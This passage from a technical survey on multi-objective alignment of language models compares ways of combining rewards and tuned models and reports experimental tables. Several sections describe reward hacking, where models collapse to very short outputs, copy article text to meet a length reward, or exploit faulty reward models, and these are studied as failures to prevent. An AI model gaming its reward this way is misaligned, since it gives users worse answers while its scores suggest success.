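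λ E_q[ log( qₖ/p₀ ) ] − λ KL(q‖p₀) = −λ KL(q‖qₖ).

Maximising the lowest total is therefore the same as minimising the largest KL divergence from the combined model to any of the tuned models. The worst-off group is the one whose own optimum is furthest from the combined model, which may not be the group with the lowest reward.

The solution is a geometric mean whose weights minimise the average, over prompts, of

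log Σₓ Πₖ qₖ(x)^wₖ.

MPO estimates this quantity from the base model's responses and adjusts the weights step by step. The tuned models themselves do not change.

In the risky-prompt example, the best weights are about 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.49 for safety. The combined model still gives the harmful answer 18% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the model that minimises the soft worst-case loss. MPO protects each group's average result, whereas the soft worst-case loss penalises every response that does badly on any objective.

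Wang, Gui and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5 7B, with models tuned by DPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| Temperature | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soups, equal weights | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
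| 0.5 | Retraining for the worst-off group | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 0.1 | Rewarded soups, equal weights | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| 0.1 | Retraining for the worst-off group | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |

MPO has the best minimum at both temperatures. At 0.1, however, that minimum is only 46.3%, so MPO lost to the original model on helpfulness more often than it won. The stronger penalty is therefore the better setting for MPO.

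At the lower temperature, MPO gave the humour model almost no weight, because the harmlessness model already scored well on humour. Finding the weights took about 2.5 GPU hours, compared with about 10 for retraining with reinforcement learning. But a developer must keep several models in memory and recalculate the weights after adding an objective.

### Calibrating an ensemble against reward hacking

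Equal or worst-case weights treat all the models and rewards as trustworthy. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), a method by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, instead uses a small set of reliable examples to learn how much to trust each one. It scores whole candidate responses by a weighted sum of log-probabilities and rewards, then either selects one by soft best-of-n sampling or takes the one with the highest score. Working with whole responses avoids the token-level approximation.

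Their first test used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and an artificial reward whose accuracy they could control. They calibrated the weights on 200 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 4,041 others. As the reward became less accurate, relying on it alone made the answers less accurate just as fast. The calibrated combination generally did better than the model or the reward alone, and it gave the reward less weight when the reward was unreliable.

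The second test used four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and all four scored them. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model writing the solutions | One sample | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score | Best uncalibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
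| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing among many candidates, since the best uncalibrated method does nearly as well. For solutions written by Gemma, calibration gave Phi a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own score close to zero. The Gemma solutions selected this way were still less accurate than a single solution from Phi.

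The benefit of adding models also depends on whether they make different mistakes. Assuming normally distributed scores, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino derive a formula for the combined accuracy of equally reliable models on two-choice questions. If one model is right 69% of the time, four with independent errors reach 84%. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, four reach only 74%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

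These tests support calibrating weights when a reward may be wrong. They provide little evidence about conflicting objectives, because every model and reward served the same goal of producing a correct answer.

### Experts inside one network

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, try to reduce the resources needed to run several models. They compress the difference between each tuned model's parameters and the base model's into a small add-on called an adapter. They also merge these differences to make adapters for particular combinations of objectives. Small trained networks called routers set how much each adapter contributes at each layer, depending on the text. A user's preferences determine which adapters and routers the system uses.

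This design adds the adapters' outputs inside one network, which then produces a single set of next-token probabilities. Although it is called a mixture of experts, it therefore does not sample from a mixture of the tuned models.

With equal weights on five objectives, the method averaged 62.1, compared with 60.0 for multi-objective decoding and 58.2 for rewarded soups. In a separate timing test with three objectives, it took 1.23 times as long as running one model, while multi-objective decoding took 3.10 times as long. Training each router took about three hours on four GPUs, after the single-objective models were ready.

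Results on unfamiliar data were less consistent. On HelpSteer2, the method scored 0.66 when the user wanted both helpful and harmless responses, while rewarded soups scored 0.74, multi-objective decoding 0.77, and the best competing methods 0.95. When the user also wanted humour, it outscored all of them, with 1.01. The method trains its routers with a smooth worst-case objective, so it also falls between combining finished models and training on several rewards.

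### The missing test of a literal mixture

None of these experiments draws one tuned model at random for each response, so they do not directly test the mixture in the soft-min theorem. No published test with separately aligned language models appears to draw models this way.

A mixture's expected score can still be calculated, because it is the weighted average of its components' scores. Shi and colleagues combined three Tülu 2 models, one tuned for coding, one for safety and one on general feedback. The table compares their results with calculated scores for mixtures that use the same weights. Toxicity is the only measure where lower is better.

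| Model or combination | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General feedback model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights: mixture (calculated) | 48.9 | 42.7 | 2.0 | 31.8 |
| Equal weights: multi-objective decoding | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% feedback: mixture (calculated) | 49.1 | 36.7 | 3.9 | 38.0 |
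| Same weights: multi-objective decoding | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

Multi-objective decoding beats the mixture on every measure with the second set of weights, and on every measure except coding with equal weights. Its coding score with equal weights is 22.0, which is lower than that of any of the three models. A mixture's average score cannot be lower than the lowest score among its models.

A rough calculation for the MPO experiment, which assumes that ties were about equally common for each tuned model, gives a closer result. An equal mixture would win about 48%, 49% and 49% of comparisons at a temperature of 0.5, well below MPO. At 0.1, it would win about 47%, 53% and 47%, and its lowest win rate would be about one point higher than MPO's.

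These calculations cover average quality but not the main reason to use a mixture, which is to preserve different kinds of responses. To test that, researchers could show users several responses and record the best one for each objective. They could also check how close any model q that samples its responses comes to the soft-min optimum by estimating

KL(q‖q_mix) = E_q[ log q(x) − log Σₖ πₖqₖ(x) ].

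This requires only responses from q and their log-probabilities under q and the tuned models. It would measure distance from the mixture of the tuned models, and those models may differ from the exact optima.

### What reward scores can show

Reward models make it easy to compare methods across many sets of weights. Researchers can use them to check whether increasing the weight on harmlessness raises harmlessness scores, and how much it lowers helpfulness scores. They are less reliable for judging whether the responses are good. Shi and colleagues warn that higher rewards alone do not establish that a method is better, since a model may have learned to exploit the reward.

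Liu and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. As the KL penalty weakened, more summaries had the right length, but their overall quality got worse. A model could earn the full reward by copying 40 to 50 tokens of the article.

Measuring the KL divergence from the base alongside the reward would help reveal such problems, but Shi and colleagues could not measure it because their method picks tokens deterministically, so they published sample responses instead. Using a language model as a judge provides a second check, though Wang, Gui and colleagues note that its judgements depend on how the prompt is worded.

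Average scores also don't show how quality is distributed. A model that always compromises can have the same averages as one that alternates between perfectly helpful and perfectly safe responses.

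## Experiments that train one language model on several rewards

A developer who wants one network, rather than several tuned models to combine, can train it on all the rewards at once. The formulas give the best distribution for each way of combining the costs, but training approaches that distribution through many small updates, and the network cannot represent every distribution. In experiments, one objective often gets worse while the combined reward rises, and the responses often become less varied.

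### When raising the total lowers one objective

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the word "interference" for training in which some objectives improve while another declines. They start from an idealised update. If p is the current model and s(x) is the combined reward, a step of size η gives

p⁺(x) ∝ p(x) exp(η s(x)).

This is the Gibbs formula with the current model as the base and a temperature of 1/η. For a small step, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, so the expected reward on objective m changes by approximately

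η Cov_p(rₘ, s).

The step therefore improves an objective if outputs with a high combined reward also tend to score well on it, and worsens it if they tend to score badly.

When s is a weighted sum of the rewards, Cov(rₘ, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ). In the risky-prompt example, the variances under the base model are 0.176 for unhelpfulness and 0.212 for harmfulness, and the covariance is −0.051. If the weights add up to one, the first step reduces unhelpfulness only if the weight on unhelpfulness is above 0.22.

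The sign can also change during training. With weights of 0.3 on unhelpfulness and 0.7 on harmfulness, the early steps mostly remove answer D, which is both unhelpful and harmful. Later steps mostly remove A, which is helpful but harmful. As the temperature of the exact optimum falls to 0.1, expected unhelpfulness drops from 0.73 to 0.72 and then climbs to 0.82, while expected harmfulness falls from 0.63 to 0.08. Results on one objective can get worse even when training works perfectly, because the chosen weights favour the other.

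Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining rewards and a new one on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test used mathematics problems from MATH-500, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15% of its range while another improved.

Of 30 runs with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, 19 met this definition, and accuracy was the objective that fell in each. Eighteen of those runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. The newer Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three objectives under most methods. Among the larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy also fell on all except Qwen3-8B.

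Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak with the single reward and by 0.141 with the sum, so most of the decline with the sum came from the other two rewards.

Writing short outputs was often an easy way for the models to gain reward. In a programming test, average length fell from 73 tokens to 19, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their score for covering the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054, but their faithfulness score rose, since a four-token summary contains little that could be wrong.

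The covariance rule explains some of these results. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined reward on 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value. But mathematical accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the combined reward was almost never negative. The rule describes one small, ideal update to a distribution, so it can miss the cumulative effects of many updates to a network.

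To study those effects, Lu and Jiang look for conditions under which the gradient stays large enough to keep improving the combined reward V:

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ (V_best − V), with μ above zero.

Their lower bound on μ is weak when the model rarely produces the best answer or when the updates for different tokens cancel. This may explain why the same training works on one model and stalls on another. Even a high μ guarantees progress only on the total, so it does not rule out interference.

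### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its average covariance with the update is below a target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859, so the two changes roughly cancel in an equally weighted total. Accuracy's average covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, until it was 74% of the total weight. This looks more like a gradual change of priorities than a way to improve every objective. COVER also did not prevent the collapse of the news summaries.

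Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, had earlier proposed two ways to adjust rewards during training. The one for users with stated preferences keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. This number is higher when the latest version of the model adds to the hypervolume of the versions found so far.

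This method gave mixed results and saved few training steps. It also has a problem with GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of answers, so a common multiplier cancels unless the reward contains another term, such as a KL penalty.

Without stated preferences, their other method changes the weights themselves. At each step, it multiplies the weight of objective i by the exponential of a constant times

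⟨∇Jᵢ, Σₖ ∇Jₖ⟩,

where Jₖ is the expected reward on objective k, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient and if learning it also helps the others.

The table compares this method with the most accurate of three fixed weightings. The model was Qwen3-8B, the task was MATH-500, and each figure is an average over the Pareto-optimal versions from a run. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

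| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO | Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE | Changing | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO | Changing | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, because the model quickly learned to be brief, while accuracy needed more work. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate, and changing the weights helped little. In Lu and Jiang's later tests, the method did not prevent interference either. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

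Gradient-balancing methods choose the weights at each step so that no objective gets worse. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the weighted average of the objectives' gradients that has the smallest length. Suppose two losses have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Moving against their plain average, (0, 1), reduces only the second loss. MGDA gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average is (0.5, 0.5), and moving against it reduces both losses at the same rate.

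However, MGDA can stall because it gives more weight to small gradients, including those of objectives the model has already mastered. In Lu and Jiang's test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with MGDA fell by 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) addresses this by dividing each gradient by its loss before calculating the weights, so that an objective with a large remaining loss counts for more.

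They applied the method to DPO, using separate preference data for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best answers in the dataset. On Gemma-2-2b, their method improved the win rate minus the loss rate by 2.3 percentage points over the original model, and no other method gave a statistically significant gain. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the improvement was 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for a version of MGDA that scales every gradient to the same length.

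The gains are modest, and the objectives seldom conflict. All the data came from the same pool of responses, and honesty and truthfulness overlap. The KL coefficient was also high, at 0.5, and the penalty pulls every objective's gradient towards the base model. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect their method to help more when objectives conflict more directly.

### Fixed weights and the theory of averages

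Lu, Wang and colleagues vary the reward weights because a fixed weighted sum can miss inward-curving parts of the Pareto front. This is consistent with the proof that weighted sums give the best possible averages. The proof allows any distribution, but a single network may be unable to represent an average of two other networks' distributions.

Changing the weights during training does not obviously solve that problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues shrink the step size so that the weights settle, after which their method is ordinary weighted-sum training. Its advantage must come from how the weights change before they settle or from the final weights it finds. They compared it with only three fixed weightings, and the fronts consist of versions saved during training, so faster learning could produce the same result. The theorem about averages also assumes a KL penalty, which these runs did not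 have.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that weighting affects how well a limited network learns, but they do not show that the best weighted sum cannot be reached in principle.

### Requiring every score to be good

Worst-case training puts more weight on whichever objective is doing worst. At every step, one such method, GroupDRO, multiplies each objective's weight by the exponential of its loss and then rescales the weights. In tests by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, it gave the best honesty results on Gemma but no significant overall gain. A related approach, MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), maximises the reward of the worst-off group of users.

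Lu and Jiang included smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises a soft worst-case loss, in their comparison. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it finished with an accuracy of 0.44, slightly above COVER's 0.42, but its answers were three to four times as long. Its accuracy still fell by at least 0.10 from its peak, so the soft worst-case loss did not remove interference.

The same idea can protect against errors in a single reward. A conservative ensemble is a set of reward models trained to measure the same quality, and its reward is the lowest of their scores. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found later that year that ensembles do not eliminate it, because reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

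Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a softer way to require every score to be good. They call an answer good on objective k if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the usual model of preferences, this has probability σ(rₖ − rₖ,ref), where rₖ,ref is the reference answer's reward. They replace each reward with the logarithm of that probability and add the results:

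u(x) = Σₖ log σ( rₖ(x) − rₖ,ref ).

Because u is a sum of log-probabilities, it equals the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different objectives are independent for a given answer, this is the log-probability that the answer is judged good on all of them. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal model's distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being judged good on every objective.

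For example, suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum. With the transformation, the chance of beating the reference on both is 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other, so training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

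The transformation also reduces the benefit of raising a score that is already high. If an answer's chance of beating the reference goes from 99% to 99.9%, the raw reward makes it ten times as likely relative to other answers, but the transformed reward makes it only 1% more likely. A reward model probably cannot measure such a small difference, so the transformation gives less weight to the reward model's errors.

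Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested transformed rewards on a small version of PaLM 2. They used an evaluator kept out of training to check whether answers were more helpful and more harmless than the starting model's median answer. The transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. The gap was largest when the model had moved far from its starting point and the raw rewards had led to reward hacking.

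The transformed rewards also reduced the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Using zero instead of a reference for each prompt gave worse results than the raw reward.

### Why one overrated score can mislead a soft minimum

The soft-min loss reverses this requirement. Each term exp(−fₖ/λₖ) can represent a judge's chance of approving an answer, and the loss depends on a weighted sum of these chances instead of their product, so it is enough for one judge to be likely to approve.

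Suppose a faulty reward model overrates the helpfulness of answer D, which is useless and harmful. D's true unhelpfulness is 1, but the reward model gives it 0, or even −0.5, which should be impossible. The table shows how often each rule then produces D at a temperature of 0.1 with equal weights.

| Rule | Correct score, 1 | Faulty score, 0 | Faulty score, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum, old constants Zₖ | below 0.01% | 49% | 99% |
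| Soft minimum, constants recalculated | below 0.01% | 33% | 50% |
| Weighted sum | 0.2% | 24% | 80% |
| Soft worst case | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The soft worst-case rule is barely affected, because D still has a bad harmfulness score. The weighted sum is vulnerable too, but a good score on one objective can only partly offset a bad score on another. With a faulty score of 0, halving the temperature reduces D to 6% under the weighted sum, because C has a better total, while the exact mixture still gives D a third of the time.

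Recalculating the constants Zₖ confines the effect of a faulty reward to its own component, which supplies a share πₖ of the outputs. But if the sample used to estimate Zₖ misses a rare, overrated output, the estimate is too small and the faulty component can still dominate the mixture.

The KL penalty gives some protection against an overrated output if the base model rarely produces it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an example in which the base model follows a standard normal distribution and the trained model puts 5% of its probability in a new peak six standard deviations away. This peak adds about 0.70 to KL(q‖p₀), the usual penalty, but only about 0.05 to KL(p₀‖q). The penalty does little against answer D because D is the base model's most common response. Even for rare outputs, the protection is limited. At a temperature of 0.1, overrating an output by one full point multiplies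 its odds within its component by about 22,000, which is enough to make many rare outputs common.

### Training a mixture with preference data

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, come closest to training on the soft-min loss. Their model is a mixture of several components, and they combine the components' rewards as

r(x) = log Σₖ wₖ exp(rₖ(x)).

This is the negative of the soft-min loss, with wₖ in place of πₖ/Zₖ and each cost measured in units of its temperature.

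Their penalty is different, because it applies to each component separately. Let hₖ be component k's distribution and let q be the mixture Σₖ wₖhₖ. If all the components start from the same base, the average penalty is

Σₖ wₖ KL(hₖ‖p₀) = KL(q‖p₀) + Σₖ wₖ KL(hₖ‖q).

The last term is zero only when all the components are identical. For fixed weights, the exact optimum therefore consists of identical copies of the distribution that maximises E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p₀), where β is the coefficient on the penalty. At β = 1, each copy is the soft-min optimum. Bohne and colleagues state a separate optimum for each component, but under their definitions the adjusted reward in the theorem equals r for every component.

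The components can differ because the training procedure divides the preference data between them. For each pair of answers, it estimates how likely each component's reward is to explain the preference. It then uses these estimates to weight each component's DPO update and adjusts the mixture weights to match.

They tested this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by training it to write film reviews that were positive, informative and grammatical. The three components' average responsibilities on their matching preference data ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, so the components specialised only slightly. The table shows average rewards on 10,000 test prompts.

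| Model | Positive sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mixture with shared lower layers | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mixture of separate networks | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Both mixtures were better than DPO on two objectives and worse on informativeness. The mixture of separate networks had about three times as many parameters, which may explain part of its gain.

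With shared layers, the three components scored 0.396, 0.394 and 0.342 for informativeness when used alone. A mixture that picks one component for each review would score about 0.38 with equal weights, and could not score below 0.342 with any weights. The reported score of 0.326 suggests that the system combined the components at each token, which gives a different distribution from a mixture of whole responses.

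A second version, MoE-DPO, sets the weights according to the prompt. Trained on both film and book reviews, it scored 0.639 and 0.734 for positive sentiment, while ordinary DPO scored 0.603 and 0.648. Prompt-dependent weights help when the prompt indicates which objective applies, but this experiment does not test whether a model can preserve several kinds of answer to the same prompt.

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues also train a network with several output heads. They use a vector of rewards and let users adjust the balance when they generate a response. They report better results on several objectives at once, with smaller trade-offs.

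### How training can lose a component

For any model q, the soft-min total is exactly KL(q‖q_mix). The only perfect solution includes every component, but a model that drops one can still have a low total. If it drops component k and keeps the others in proportion, its total is at most

log( 1/(1 − πₖ) ).

The limit is 0.69 for a component with a weight of one half and only 0.11 for one with a weight of one tenth. In the risky-prompt example, a model that has learned only q₁ has a total of 0.68, although it almost never gives a safe refusal.

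A limited network can get stuck at such a solution. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. When the fitted curve is the KL's first argument, the KL has two local minima, one near each peak, and the starting point can determine which one training finds.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it trains on the model's own outputs. If only one in a thousand of the model's answers comes from a given component, a batch of 64 answers contains none from that component 94% of the time. Training batches therefore provide little direct evidence that those answers should be more probable.

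Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, show this kind of collapse in a small diffusion model. GRPO with a KL penalty ended at a single high-reward peak, while their method covered all the high-reward peaks. Their method compares each output's share of the probability within a group with a target share based on its reward, and raises the probability of outputs that fall below their target.

On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the method increased diversity by an average of 9.1% over the best existing methods, with competitive rewards. The small experiment is less conclusive about training failures, because at a low temperature small differences in reward can make the exact optimum itself concentrate on one peak. The method compares only outputs that the model has sampled, so it cannot directly restore a kind of output that never appears.

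Supervised training on pooled samples avoids this problem. The developer draws an objective k with probability πₖ, samples a response from the tuned model qₖ, and repeats this to build a dataset. Training a new network to predict these responses minimises KL(q_mix‖q), up to a constant. With the KL in this direction, the model that reproduces only q₁ has a divergence of about 4.0 instead of 0.68, because half the dataset consists of responses it almost never gives.

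A network trained on whole responses pooled from the tuned models also learns the correct weights, which change from token to token. Training it to match a fixed average of the tuned models' predictions at every token would instead keep the weights constant.

The direction of the KL also matters in this token-by-token matching. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) proves that putting the trained model first in the KL replaces the arithmetic mean of the teachers' predictions with their geometric mean, the kind of compromise that a weighted sum produces.

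The drawbacks of supervised training are that it requires a tuned model for each objective and reproduces those models' errors. If the new network is too small to represent the mixture, it may also spread probability over responses that no component would give, just as a single bell curve fitted to cover two peaks is centred between them.

If responses fall into known categories, a developer can also use reinforcement learning to control the share of responses in each one. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often sampled responses fall into each category and bases the reward on the difference from a target distribution. This could help preserve the shares πₖ in a mixture, provided that a program can classify each response.

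### Loss of diversity

Even with one reward, alignment can make responses much less varied. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain how this happens when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the base model gives both equally often. The usual preference model sets the difference in reward to log(0.8/0.2). The optimum at temperature λ therefore gives the two answers odds of

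(0.8/0.2)^(1/λ).

At a temperature of 0.1, the odds are about a million to one, and the model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse", in the sense that every output the base model can produce keeps a nonzero probability.

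The formula reconciles these accounts. The reward creates the preference for the majority answer, and dividing the reward by a small temperature turns a modest preference into near certainty. With λ = 1, the ordinary KL penalty would give the answers 80% and 20% of the probability. The minority answer's probability never reaches zero, but one in a million is too small to help the people who prefer that answer.

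Equal rewards do not guarantee variety, because the optimum keeps the base model's odds between answers with equal reward. GX-Chen and colleagues identify equal rewards and weak KL penalties as common settings in which the target distribution is itself narrow, so better training would not help. Their method, MARA, changes the target so that it has several peaks. The constants πₖ/Zₖ in the soft-min loss do not solve this problem, because they correct imbalances between components but not within one.

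Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards variety, with coefficient α, and the other keeps responses likely under the base, with coefficient β. The optimum becomes

q(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(β/α) exp( r(x)/α ).

Setting α equal to β gives the usual KL penalty. With α = 1, the two answers in the example appear 80% and 20% of the time, even if β is small. A mixture with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 can produce a similar split, but the developer must first separate the two groups' preferences and tune a model for each, whereas Soft Preference Learning works with the pooled comparisons.

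An experiment on Mistral 7B compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature, and in six it also beat more refined sampling methods. DPO's responses soon became unintelligible at high sampling temperatures, whereas Soft Preference Learning lost quality more gradually.

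Variety also helped on the hardest school mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. With Soft Preference Learning, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary DPO, and 84 attempts were enough to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems, because a model that concentrates on its best approach is more likely to succeed in the first few attempts.
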